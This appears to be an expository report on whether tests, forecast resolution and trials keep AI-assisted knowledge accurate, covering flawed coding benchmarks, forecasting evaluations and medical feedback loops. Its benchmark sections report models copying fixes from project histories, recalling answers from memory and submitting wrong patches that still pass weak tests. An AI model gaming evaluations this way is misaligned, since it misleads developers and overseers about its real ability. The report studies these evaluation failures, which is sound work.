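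A model can pass a broken task. The best model failed fewer than 20% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, at least a third of the broken ones must count as solved. Some broken tasks have tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

Models may have solved some coding tasks from memory or by looking up the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. OpenAI had seen a similar problem with SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model recalled a parameter from a later release of the software in its written reasoning.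 A patch produced this way may be good code, but it is little evidence that the model could fix a new fault.

### Wrong patches that pass

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks. They ran these on patches that had already passed, compared the results with those of the human fix, and reviewed the differences by hand. They found 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as passes. One task asked for a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. In the original test, both the x and y inputs had missing values. One AI's patch passed that test but failed with an error when only x had missing values. Some of the other wrong patches had passed because the benchmark's software misread the test logs.

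In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a model write deliberately wrong patches that still passed the tests, then write new tests to catch them. They ran the stronger tests on 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 top-ranked systems. The tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%), and the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, 25 patches failed because they could not handle a password stored as a number instead of text.

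The extra tests from *UTBoost* rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, about 1%. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study of three systems, which estimated that 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how hard researchers look for errors, and a low figure may only mean that they stopped early.

Stronger tests can also reject correct code. Yu, Cao and colleagues checked their new tests by hand, found them too strict on 53 of the 500 tasks, and corrected them. A patch can be right without matching the human fix. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct were written differently from the developers' own.

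METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) asked whether the people who maintain the software would accept the patches. METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI patches and 47 human ones without knowing who had written them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which had been added to the software years earlier, so METR used that figure as the baseline for the AI patches. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

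Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, but the maintainers rejected others for their style or for ignoring the project's conventions. The systems had no chance to revise their work after criticism, and the newest model dated from 2025. METR's maintainers also reviewed a few patches that had failed the tests, and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues. OpenAI's figure for wrongful rejection by tests is much higher, probably because it chose tasks that o3 kept failing.

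### Whether people still read the code

Code review, in which a second person reads a change before it is merged into the main code, can catch errors that tests miss. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests, or proposed changes, per engineer. By the end of the study, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them.

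| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. An AI reviewer that only reads the code does not provide an external check.

The merge rate is a poor measure of quality because the review process that determines it had changed. Reverts, in which developers undo a change after merging it, seem more informative, and their share of all pull requests fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out costs that don't show up in reverts.

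Developers revert a faulty change only if they notice the fault. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious fault, and developers notice and revert half of them. The revert rate is 2%. If the number of faulty changes doubles to 80 but developers catch only a quarter, the revert rate is still 2%, while the number of faulty changes left in the software rises from 20 to 60.

Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes were for old faults or new ones. They found that in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature, but some faults take much longer to appear.

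The evidence on how closely people review code in public projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that contributors closed, without explicit review, most pull requests that a person had written with AI. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five AI agents it studied drew more comments on average than human ones. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that human review comments per line of code fell in leading open-source AI projects as output grew. They also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

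*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that merging without review is uncommon, and almost never happens in the median project. Among projects that do it, the rate for AI agents' pull requests is 25% for bug fixes, 41% for reorganizing code and 69% for tests, compared with 8% to 14% for human pull requests. These projects are least likely to review the agents' tests, which will determine whether later code passes. Skipping that review is riskier than it looks, even though a bad test can't crash the product.

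### What catches errors after release

Once software is in use, people run it on inputs that no tester chose. In the working-days example, a user who enters a Friday and a Monday gets the wrong answer, 4. Someone planning a delivery may notice that this is too many, but someone who feeds the result into a payroll calculation may not.

Ordinary use is less likely to expose security faults. Yu, Cao and colleagues warn that patches that pass weak tests may omit checks on user input, which could make the software vulnerable to attack. The program can work normally for years until a security researcher or an attacker tries a malicious input.

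User reports often lead to better tests. Many SWE-bench tasks began when someone reported a fault in code the project had already accepted. The developers fixed it and added a test that failed on the old code. If a later change, by a person or an AI, brings the fault back, that test will catch it.

### How people found the flaws in the benchmarks

People came to trust the benchmarks before anyone had checked them thoroughly. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, was confident that only 5–10% of SWE-bench Verified tasks were flawed. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* calls that benchmark a "clearer signal" of advanced coding ability.

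OpenAI began to doubt SWE-bench Verified when progress slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The company asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. Five months after recommending SWE-bench Pro, it withdrew the recommendation. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one person says they audited the entire benchmark, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, and reported this to the maintainers but got no reply.

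The tasks and tests were public, so outsiders could justify these corrections with evidence, whatever their standing. They could run a wrong patch and show that it passed, or point to the line that rejected a right one. OpenAI says AI systems now make such flaws easier to find, because they can inspect tests and failed attempts at a scale that used to be impractical. But its engineers reported more than twice as many tests that let incomplete fixes through as its agents did, so models may be weaker at finding this more damaging kind of error.

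Newer benchmarks have flaws too. *Veritas* (2026) found that 27 of the 82 tasks it examined in Agents' Last Exam accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, and that 6 of 66 in Terminal-Bench 4.0 accept a corrupted output. In MCP-Atlas, where an AI model grades the answers, the verdict on 72 of 500 tasks changed when the model graded the same answer again.

Developers can also repair the tests they use in training. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), AI models looked for wrong patches that passed the existing tests in a set of coding tasks, and confirmed each one with an input on which it failed. The researchers turned these inputs into 493 new tests for 143 tasks. They kept a test only if it accepted the human fix and every patch the models had not marked as wrong. Two of the researchers judged 15 of the marked patches without seeing the models' verdicts. One found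 10 wrong and the other found 12, so some of the new tests may reject correct code.

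## Do resolved forecasts keep forecasters accurate?

A developer can rerun a test repeatedly, but a forecast gets its result only once, after the event. The question then "resolves", meaning someone declares the outcome under rules written beforehand. How many cars Tesla delivers in a quarter hardly depends on what forecasters expected, so resolution is an external check on such a forecast. One resolution shows little about a forecaster's accuracy, however, because an event with a 70% chance will fail to happen 30% of the time. Judging accuracy takes a long record of forecasts and a way to score them.

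### Scoring a probability

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she gives. Calibration alone can mislead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a papal election with 100 cardinals. Someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because one in a hundred wins. A better-informed forecaster might give 10% to each of five front-runners and 0.5% to everyone else. If one of the five wins, that is 20% of them rather than 10%, so her calibration is worse.

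The Brier score ranks these two forecasters correctly. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Averaged over all the cardinals, the first scores 0.0099 and the second 0.0085.

The Brier score also gives people a reason to state the probability they actually believe. The table shows the options for a forecaster who believes a bill has a 70% chance of passing.

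| Stated probability | Score if the bill passes | Score if it fails | Average score she should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

A forecaster who believes an event has probability q and states p should expect a Brier score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. Her forecast affects only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q. A scoring rule is proper if honesty gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% is not strictly proper, because it treats 51% and 99% the same.

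A prize for first place can weaken the incentive to forecast honestly. Suppose twenty questions all depend on an evenly matched election. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and scores 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who treats one party's victory as certain scores 0 or 1, which is worse on average. But if ten gamblers enter, five on each side, five will finish ahead of the honest forecaster whoever wins. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning. They say it is unclear whether AI forecasters do anything similar, but a developer who picks the top system from a long leaderboard may still be picking a lucky, overconfident one.

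### How long a record has to be

It takes about 180 resolved questions to tell a forecaster who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time. This assumes a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, an 80% chance of detecting one that is, and a known benchmark of 60%. Two forecasters who answer separate sets of questions would need about 360 each, and more if many of the questions depend on the same few events. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that in a 50-question tournament, a forecaster with a good deal of random noise in her predictions would beat a perfect one 24% of the time.

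AI systems can build up a record faster than people because they can answer hundreds of questions in a day. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a benchmark called ForecastBench, reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) that about 50 days of predictions are enough to estimate a model's performance reliably. But developers often replace their models, so a record that took years to build would describe a system that few people still used.

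### AI against human forecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Half of its questions come from databases of share prices, conflict statistics and similar figures. The rest come from forecasting platforms, including prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price of a contract serves as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability.

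In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, which also became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute had earlier projected overall parity for November 2026, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

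The superforecasters had made their forecasts only once, in July 2024, and on different questions. The benchmark adjusts for how hard each question was, but the institute warns that the comparison grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, while its own teams discuss and revise theirs. The company has a commercial interest, but its objection is reasonable. The institute has promised a new round with superforecasters.

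Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares the combined forecast of ten professional forecasters with that of the ten best AI bots on the same questions at the same time. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question in each season. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the people did better.

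| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant lead for people? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots have clearly caught up a lot, but the tournament can't show whether a small gap remains. Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring result, based on 99 questions. If the true gap were 1.25 points, detecting it reliably would take roughly 1,650 questions, or 17 seasons of 99 questions each. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

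On September 5, 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies considers such tournaments closer to exhibitions than to stringent tests, but thinks AI is now close to human performance.

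### Leaked answers, copied prices and quick questions

Waiting for questions to resolve is slow, so developers often use a backtest, in which they ask a system about past events and try to restrict it to what people knew beforehand. The answers can leak in several ways, for example if the model read them in training. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads a 2021 statement from the US central bank and seems to foresee rising inflation, when it may only remember that inflation rose. Such memories are hard to detect because one year has too few differing outcomes to show whether a model remembers particular quarters.

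Search tools can also leak information from after the date a forecast is supposed to be made. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to earlier dates. One result, supposedly from January 2024, highlighted the prize. The choice of questions can also give the answer away. If someone in 2025 includes "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" in a test of resolved questions, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. In one published dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for reasons like this.

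Live tournaments avoid leaked answers because nobody knows the outcomes yet, but a system can still copy the crowd. ForecastBench gives its systems the market price from ten days before the forecast is due, and Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis with a published method, measures how much the price helps, using an index where 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect. On market questions, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored about 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

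Dominus also found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and that none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison is slightly harsh on the entries because it uses the price on the day the forecast was due, which was newer than the one in the prompts. Without the correction, only Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the market. The superforecasters had also seen a price, and one of them wrote that 36% looked "about right". Parity on these questions may therefore partly reflect a shared starting point.

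Scoring only the questions that resolve quickly creates a different bias. A new system joins ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after it submits forecasts, so its record at that point covers only questions that resolved within those 50 days. This matters most for questions about whether something will happen by a distant deadline, because they resolve early only if the answer is yes. If 100 events each have a 30% chance of happening within ten years, perhaps three will have happened after one year, and only those three questions will have resolved. On a scale where lower is better, a forecaster who said 30% for every event scores 0.49 on them, and one who said 99% scores almost zero. After ten years, when all 100 questions have resolved, the first forecaster averages 0.21 and the second 0.69. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in another dataset had resolved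 early in this way.

### When the loop reaches the outcome

A belief loop can also spoil the check, because forecasts sometimes change what they predict. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if its depositors feel safe and a 95% chance if they panic. If everyone trusts the forecaster, a forecast of 5% keeps depositors calm and a forecast of 95% makes them withdraw their money. Over many such banks, both forecasts would be perfectly calibrated and have an average Brier score of 0.0475, so resolution could not show that the 95% forecast had caused most of the failures. A useful warning, by contrast, can score badly. If a 90% forecast of deaths from a flood leads officials to evacuate the town and nobody dies, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.81.

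There is little evidence so far that AI forecasts do this. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, a cofounder of the forecasting company Mantic, says that AI forecasting is "probably already having a small impact" on financial markets because customers use it in trading decisions, but this is a guess about his own industry. Another founder suggests that customers could use forecasts to decide which medical treatments to fund. A treatment forecast to fail might then never reach a trial, so the forecast would never resolve.

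People who make such decisions need conditional forecasts of what will happen if they act and what will happen if they don't, but only one of the two ever resolves. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year ago. The institute is now trying Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the outcome differs. Nobody knows how well the results carry over to real decisions.

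The loop can also make forecasters less independent. If any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 274 forecasters is no better than averaging two independent ones. Metaculus ran 62 of the 173 bots in its spring tournament and gave them all the same prompt. Combining up to ten bots seemed to help a little, but larger teams did worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals. Metaculus attributes the decline to the weaker bots in the larger teams, so it isn't clear how much shared models contributed.

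Resolving forecasts exposes mistakes that forecasters share, but often only as one bad result. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September. But events that good forecasters give a 5% chance should still happen about one time in twenty, so that miss alone is weak evidence of a mistake. Some experts also treat the whole run of underestimates as a single correlated failure. A score that only compares forecasters with each other would not show a mistake they all share.

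Market prices raise a similar problem. Another founder whom Hürriyet Daily News interviewed expects AI systems to dominate consumer prediction markets soon. The price an AI checks before forecasting may then partly reflect its own earlier trades or those of similar systems, so the AI would be double counting if it treated the price as new evidence. Traders who spot a wrong price can still profit by correcting it. FutureSearch, a company whose AI bets where it thinks the market is mistaken, made 6% on a $100,000 portfolio over about three months, though profit over such a short period is weak evidence of skill.

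Finally, someone has to declare the outcome, and the declaration can be wrong. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket, a large prediction market, has repeatedly made mistaken or disputed resolutions, and they report an error rate of 1–5% when an AI search tool resolved the questions. If 3% of resolutions are wrong, a forecaster who is certain of an event can expect a better score by saying 97% than 100%, because her score depends on the declared outcome. Random errors only add noise to a long record. It would be worse if the resolver and the forecaster relied on the same mistaken web page, because the false forecast would then earn a good score.

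### From weeks to decades

Most of this evidence covers short periods. The Metaculus Cup has a horizon of four months, while forecasts in medicine and economics often take much longer to resolve. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. So better forecasters keep an advantage for most of a year, but accuracy still declines with distance. In some fields it disappears altogether, as with weather forecasts, which become no better than chance about 15 days ahead.

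The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters with subject experts on short-range questions, as an early sign of which group might be right about long-term risks. In 2022 the institute had asked 169 people from the two groups about dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had resolved, and the two groups had done about equally well overall. Their record therefore gives no reason to prefer either group's view of the long-term risks. With only 38 questions, the comparison would probably have missed even a fairly large difference in accuracy.

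Astral Codex Ten mentions one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, but it covered only human forecasters. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an edge over AI when forecasting years ahead, although competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously.

An AI trained only on old text could practice long-range forecasting and be tested without waiting years for the results, as Forethought suggested in 2024. Developers would have to keep every later document out of the training data. They would also need to avoid a problem that Paleka and colleagues describe, in which a model trained on events in date order learns to look only a short way ahead because it has already trained on last month's events when it predicts this month's. Even a perfect version of the test would have few independent cases, a limit Shulman notes, because the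 years from 1900 to 2025 contain only five separate 25-year periods.

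## Is slow, noisy feedback enough in medicine, economics and social science?

Most questions in medicine, economics and social science have right answers, but the evidence about them arrives late, is noisy, and rarely shows what would have happened under a different choice. Sometimes the advice itself changes the outcome. Whether a belief loop corrects its errors in these fields depends on how fast good evidence builds up and whether people still gather it once they can ask an AI instead.

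### What one trial takes

Suppose a heart drug lowers the share of patients who die within a year from 10% to 9%. Among a million patients, that would save 10,000 lives. A doctor who gives the drug to 100 patients a year would expect 9 deaths instead of 10, a difference too small to notice given how much the number of deaths normally varies from year to year.

A randomized trial supplies the missing comparison. Researchers decide by lot who gets the drug, so the two groups should differ only by chance in every other way. The trial's statistical power is the probability that it detects an effect that really exists. For 80% power, with a 5% risk of seeing an effect that isn't there, the number of patients in each group is

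(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.91) / (0.10 − 0.09)² ≈ 13,500

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle term measures how much the two death rates vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference the researchers want to detect. Because the difference is squared, detecting a fall from 10% to 9.5% would take about 55,000 patients per group, roughly four times as many.

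A smaller trial can miss the drug's benefit or exaggerate it. With 1,000 patients per group, a trial would detect the benefit only about 12% of the time, and in about one trial in five, more patients would die in the group that got the drug than in the other group. The benefit would be statistically significant only if the measured death rate was at least 2.6 percentage points lower with the drug. Trials that met this threshold would show an average fall of about 3.2 points, more than three times the true effect.

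If journals and news reports favor significant results, people repeat these exaggerated figures and AI systems learn them. A trial with 27,000 patients could correct them and would be a full external check. But recruiting and following so many people might take years, and few claims get such a trial.

### Repeating published experiments

Researchers can check a published finding by replicating the study with new participants. In 2016 the economist Colin Camerer and colleagues reported replicating 18 laboratory experiments from two leading economics journals. Eleven replications produced a significant effect in the same direction as the original, and the effects averaged about two-thirds of their original size. In 2018 Camerer and another team replicated 21 social science experiments from Nature and Science, using samples that averaged about five times the size of the originals. Thirteen produced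 a significant effect in the same direction, and the effects averaged about half their original size.

If some of the original studies were too small and journals preferred significant results, as in the heart drug example, we would expect effects to shrink in replications. A replication can also fail because its participants differ from the original ones, so a failure does not always mean the first finding was false.

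The 21 experiments were published between 2010 and 2015, so the findings that failed to replicate had three to eight years to spread through textbooks, articles and training data. Both projects also chose laboratory experiments, which are comparatively easy to repeat. Economists cannot rerun a recession, and a government that raises a tax cannot observe what would have happened without the increase. Reanalyzing the same data may expose a calculation error but adds no new evidence about the economy.

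### Predictions that change the treatment

Hospital records provide feedback much faster than trials, but doctors choose treatments for reasons that may include a model's prediction. Suppose a model selects 100 of 1,000 patients for a biopsy, and the biopsies find 40 cancers. If 30 of the other 900 patients also have cancer, the records won't show those cancers until the patients fall ill. A new model trained on the biopsy results would learn only from patients the first model selected. Similarly, a surgeon who operates only on patients with good prospects never finds out how the others would have done after surgery.

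Withholding treatment can also make a prediction come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The hospital reserves the treatment for the patients a model predicts will live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it would have helped. The table adds invented numbers to this example, with 100 patients for each tumor type.

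| Policy | Slow-growing tumors: alive at six months | Fast-growing tumors: alive at six months | Total deaths | Model's discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70 | 50 | 80 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumors | 70 | 30 | 100 | 0.70 |

Discrimination is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Here the new policy has widened the gap between the two groups, so discrimination improves even though 20 more patients die. Someone monitoring only this measure would conclude that the model was working well.

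van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that discrimination cannot fall if the treatment harms nobody and doctors reserve it for patients with good predictions. The proof covers a simplified setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no trait and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one.

A useful model can look as if it is failing because people act on its predictions, as when a flood warning leads to an evacuation. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 30% risk of a heart attack and another 100 each have a 10% risk. Doctors give the first group a drug that lowers their risk to 10%. Heart attacks fall from 40 to 20, but the model's discrimination, which measures how well it separates patients who have heart attacks from those who don't, falls from 0.66 to 0.50, the same as guessing.

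Checking calibration does not show whether a model helped or harmed patients either. In both examples, the outcomes no longer match the predictions, although one model did harm and the other did good. If a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, the outcomes have not changed, so van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that it was useless for making decisions.

Retraining could make the radiotherapy error permanent. A new model trained on the hospital's later records would predict a 30% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, and its predictions would stay accurate as long as the hospital kept withholding treatment. Doctors who read the same records might come to believe that these patients could not be helped. To find the error, someone would have to resume treating some such patients, preferably in a trial that compared the two policies.

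It is unclear how often this happens in real hospitals. Some doctors do use predictions this way. For example, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer helps them avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, though that does not show that the score causes harm. Medical Brief gives the illustration of a hospital that reserves intensive rehabilitation for patients with the best predicted recovery, while the others get fewer physiotherapy sessions and recover more slowly. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that AI ethics researchers have given little attention to predictions that change what they predict, compared with bias and fairness.

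### Correcting an old error

A check that finds the right answer can still cause trouble if it responds to what people believed some time ago. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, models a group of AI agents that exchange claims while a verifier looks up the evidence. By the time the verifier replies, the agents' belief has moved. In the simplest version, the group's error in each round is

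new error = current error − strength × error from δ rounds earlier

where δ is the delay, and the strength sets how hard the verifier pushes. The table follows a belief that starts 10 units too high and has been at that level for some time.

| Round | Strength 0.8, no delay | Strength 0.8, one-round delay | Strength 0.8, two-round delay | Strength 0.3, two-round delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
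| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −6 | −6 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −2.8 | −15.6 | −1.1 |
| 8 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 21.5 | −1.6 |

With a two-round delay, the verifier keeps pushing the belief down by 8 units a round because it is still responding to the original error. By the time it responds to the belief being too low, the belief is far too low, and the verifier then pushes it too far up. The swings grow without limit. A correction of the same strength works with a one-round delay, although the belief overshoots at first, and a weaker correction works with a two-round delay.

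The highest safe strength for a delay of δ rounds is 2·sin(π/(4δ + 2)), with the angle in radians. This is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one round, 0.62 with two and 0.28 with five. Above this limit, each swing takes the belief further from the truth.

In Itkin's full model, the agents also move towards each other's beliefs, and a few of them always hold the true answer. If a is the share of an error that remains after one round of this exchange, the limit for a two-round delay is ½(√(a² + 4) − a). This is 1 when a is zero and falls towards 0.62 as a approaches 1. For a one-round delay, the limit is 1 for any a between 0 and 1.

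When feedback is slow, correction weak enough to avoid wild swings can leave a large lasting error. If something pushes the simple group's belief the wrong way by one unit every round, the error settles at 1 divided by the correction strength, which is 1.25 units at a strength of 0.8 and 3.3 at 0.3. With a five-round delay, the strength must stay below 0.28, so the error cannot settle at less than about 3.5 units.

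A health agency could overshoot like this if it campaigned against overprescribing using two-year-old figures and kept going after doctors had already cut back too far. A published trial works differently because it reports the size of the drug's effect rather than a correction to what readers believed two years ago. Readers who adopt its result reach the same figure whenever it arrives, so the delay only prolongs the old error.

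Itkin warns that the limit is a property of the equation and that applying it to ordinary fact-checking would need separate evidence. The experiments don't supply that evidence. In one, agents estimated numbers, and the prompt told them to follow a correction calculated by software. With immediate correction, at most 4% of runs had errors on both sides of the truth. With a five-round delay, 58% to 100% did, depending on which of six language models played the agents. This shows that agents can follow a delayed correction, but the researcher imposed the rule they followed.

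The other experiment was closer to ordinary fact-checking. Three agents answered 400 factual questions alongside four peers that always gave wrong answers, and another copy of the same model acted as the verifier. On one set of questions, the agents were right 59.8% of the time with immediate checks and 61.2% with a five-round delay. On the other, they were right 78.1% and 79.1% of the time. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The agents declined to answer so often that Itkin could not tell whether the delay had made their errors swing more.

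### Who pays to find out

Trials and replications need people who are willing to do the work, and a good AI adviser makes it tempting to ask instead. Alan Rogers described a version of this problem in 1988. In his simulations, people could either learn about a changing world for themselves or copy someone else, which took less effort. Copying spread, but as fewer people learned for themselves, what people copied was more often out of date. The population ended up doing no better than one in which nobody could copy, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

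Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, considers people who can either find out an answer for themselves or ask a language model. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and finding it out costs 0.3, so people who find out for themselves end up with 0.7. Asking the model is free, so its average value equals the model's accuracy. If the model is right 90% of the time, asking is worth more than finding out, and more people ask. They write down what the model told them, and the next model learns from it. Because 5% of facts change between one model and the next, accuracy falls until it reaches 70%. At that point asking and finding out are worth the same, and everyone ends up with 0.7, as they did before the model existed.

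In Le's simplest case, the model gives each answer as often as it appears in its training text, and about 12% of people must keep finding out the answer for themselves to hold accuracy at 70%. If the model always gives the majority answer instead, that share rises to about 32%, because the new answer has to outnumber the old one before the model switches to it.

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) found the same pattern in a simulation of 1,000 people and an AI that learned from all of them. Learning alone succeeded about 63% of the time, after accounting for the penalty it carried, and the best behavior had a 1% chance of changing at each step. The population's understanding of its world, as the paper measured it, settled at about 0.58 with or without the AI. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) reports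 that the paradox persisted with several AI systems but disappeared when a procedure helped people choose whom to learn from.

The paradox is weaker if people differ in their cost of finding out. When Le let this cost vary evenly between 0 and 0.6, with 30% of the training text coming directly from models, the model's accuracy settled at 81%. People's average payoff was then 0.84, and those with the highest cost gained the most.

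The paradox also disappears when checking is easy. Suppose people ask the AI, check its answer, and find out for themselves only if it is wrong. If checking lowers their payoff by 0.05 and the AI is 70% accurate, their average payoff is 0.86, so checking spreads. Because the answers they write down are correct, the AI's accuracy rises to about 93%. In Le's model, this outcome is stable only if checking lowers the payoff by less than 0.21.

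Running a function usually takes a programmer much less effort than writing one, but checking whether a drug lowers deaths may require the same trial as finding out in the first place. In Le's model, if checking takes 0.3 off people's payoff, they end up with 0.61 on average and would do better to ignore the AI. Reading a published trial takes much less effort than running one, so Le recommends tools that make it easy to compare an answer with its source. Someone still has to run the trial, though, and Le has not tested this part of the model on real users.

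Le tested the effect of outdated facts on small but real language models. Each model in a series learned partly from new text and partly from the previous model's output, and the texts described where 2,000 fictional people lived. In one version, 40% of the people moved between one model and the next, 30% of the training text was new, and each model started from the previous one's internal settings. These models gave an outdated city for 21% of the people, compared with at most 3% for models that learned only from new text. Findings about voters or consumers can also go out of date, though rarely as suddenly as an address.

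### When better advice erodes shared knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, study a related problem in which AI advice improves while the knowledge behind good decisions shrinks. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a hard case learns about the patient and adds a little to what all doctors know. She benefits from understanding her patient but gets almost nothing for adding to shared knowledge. If an AI gives her accurate advice about the patient, she puts less effort into the case and adds less to shared knowledge.

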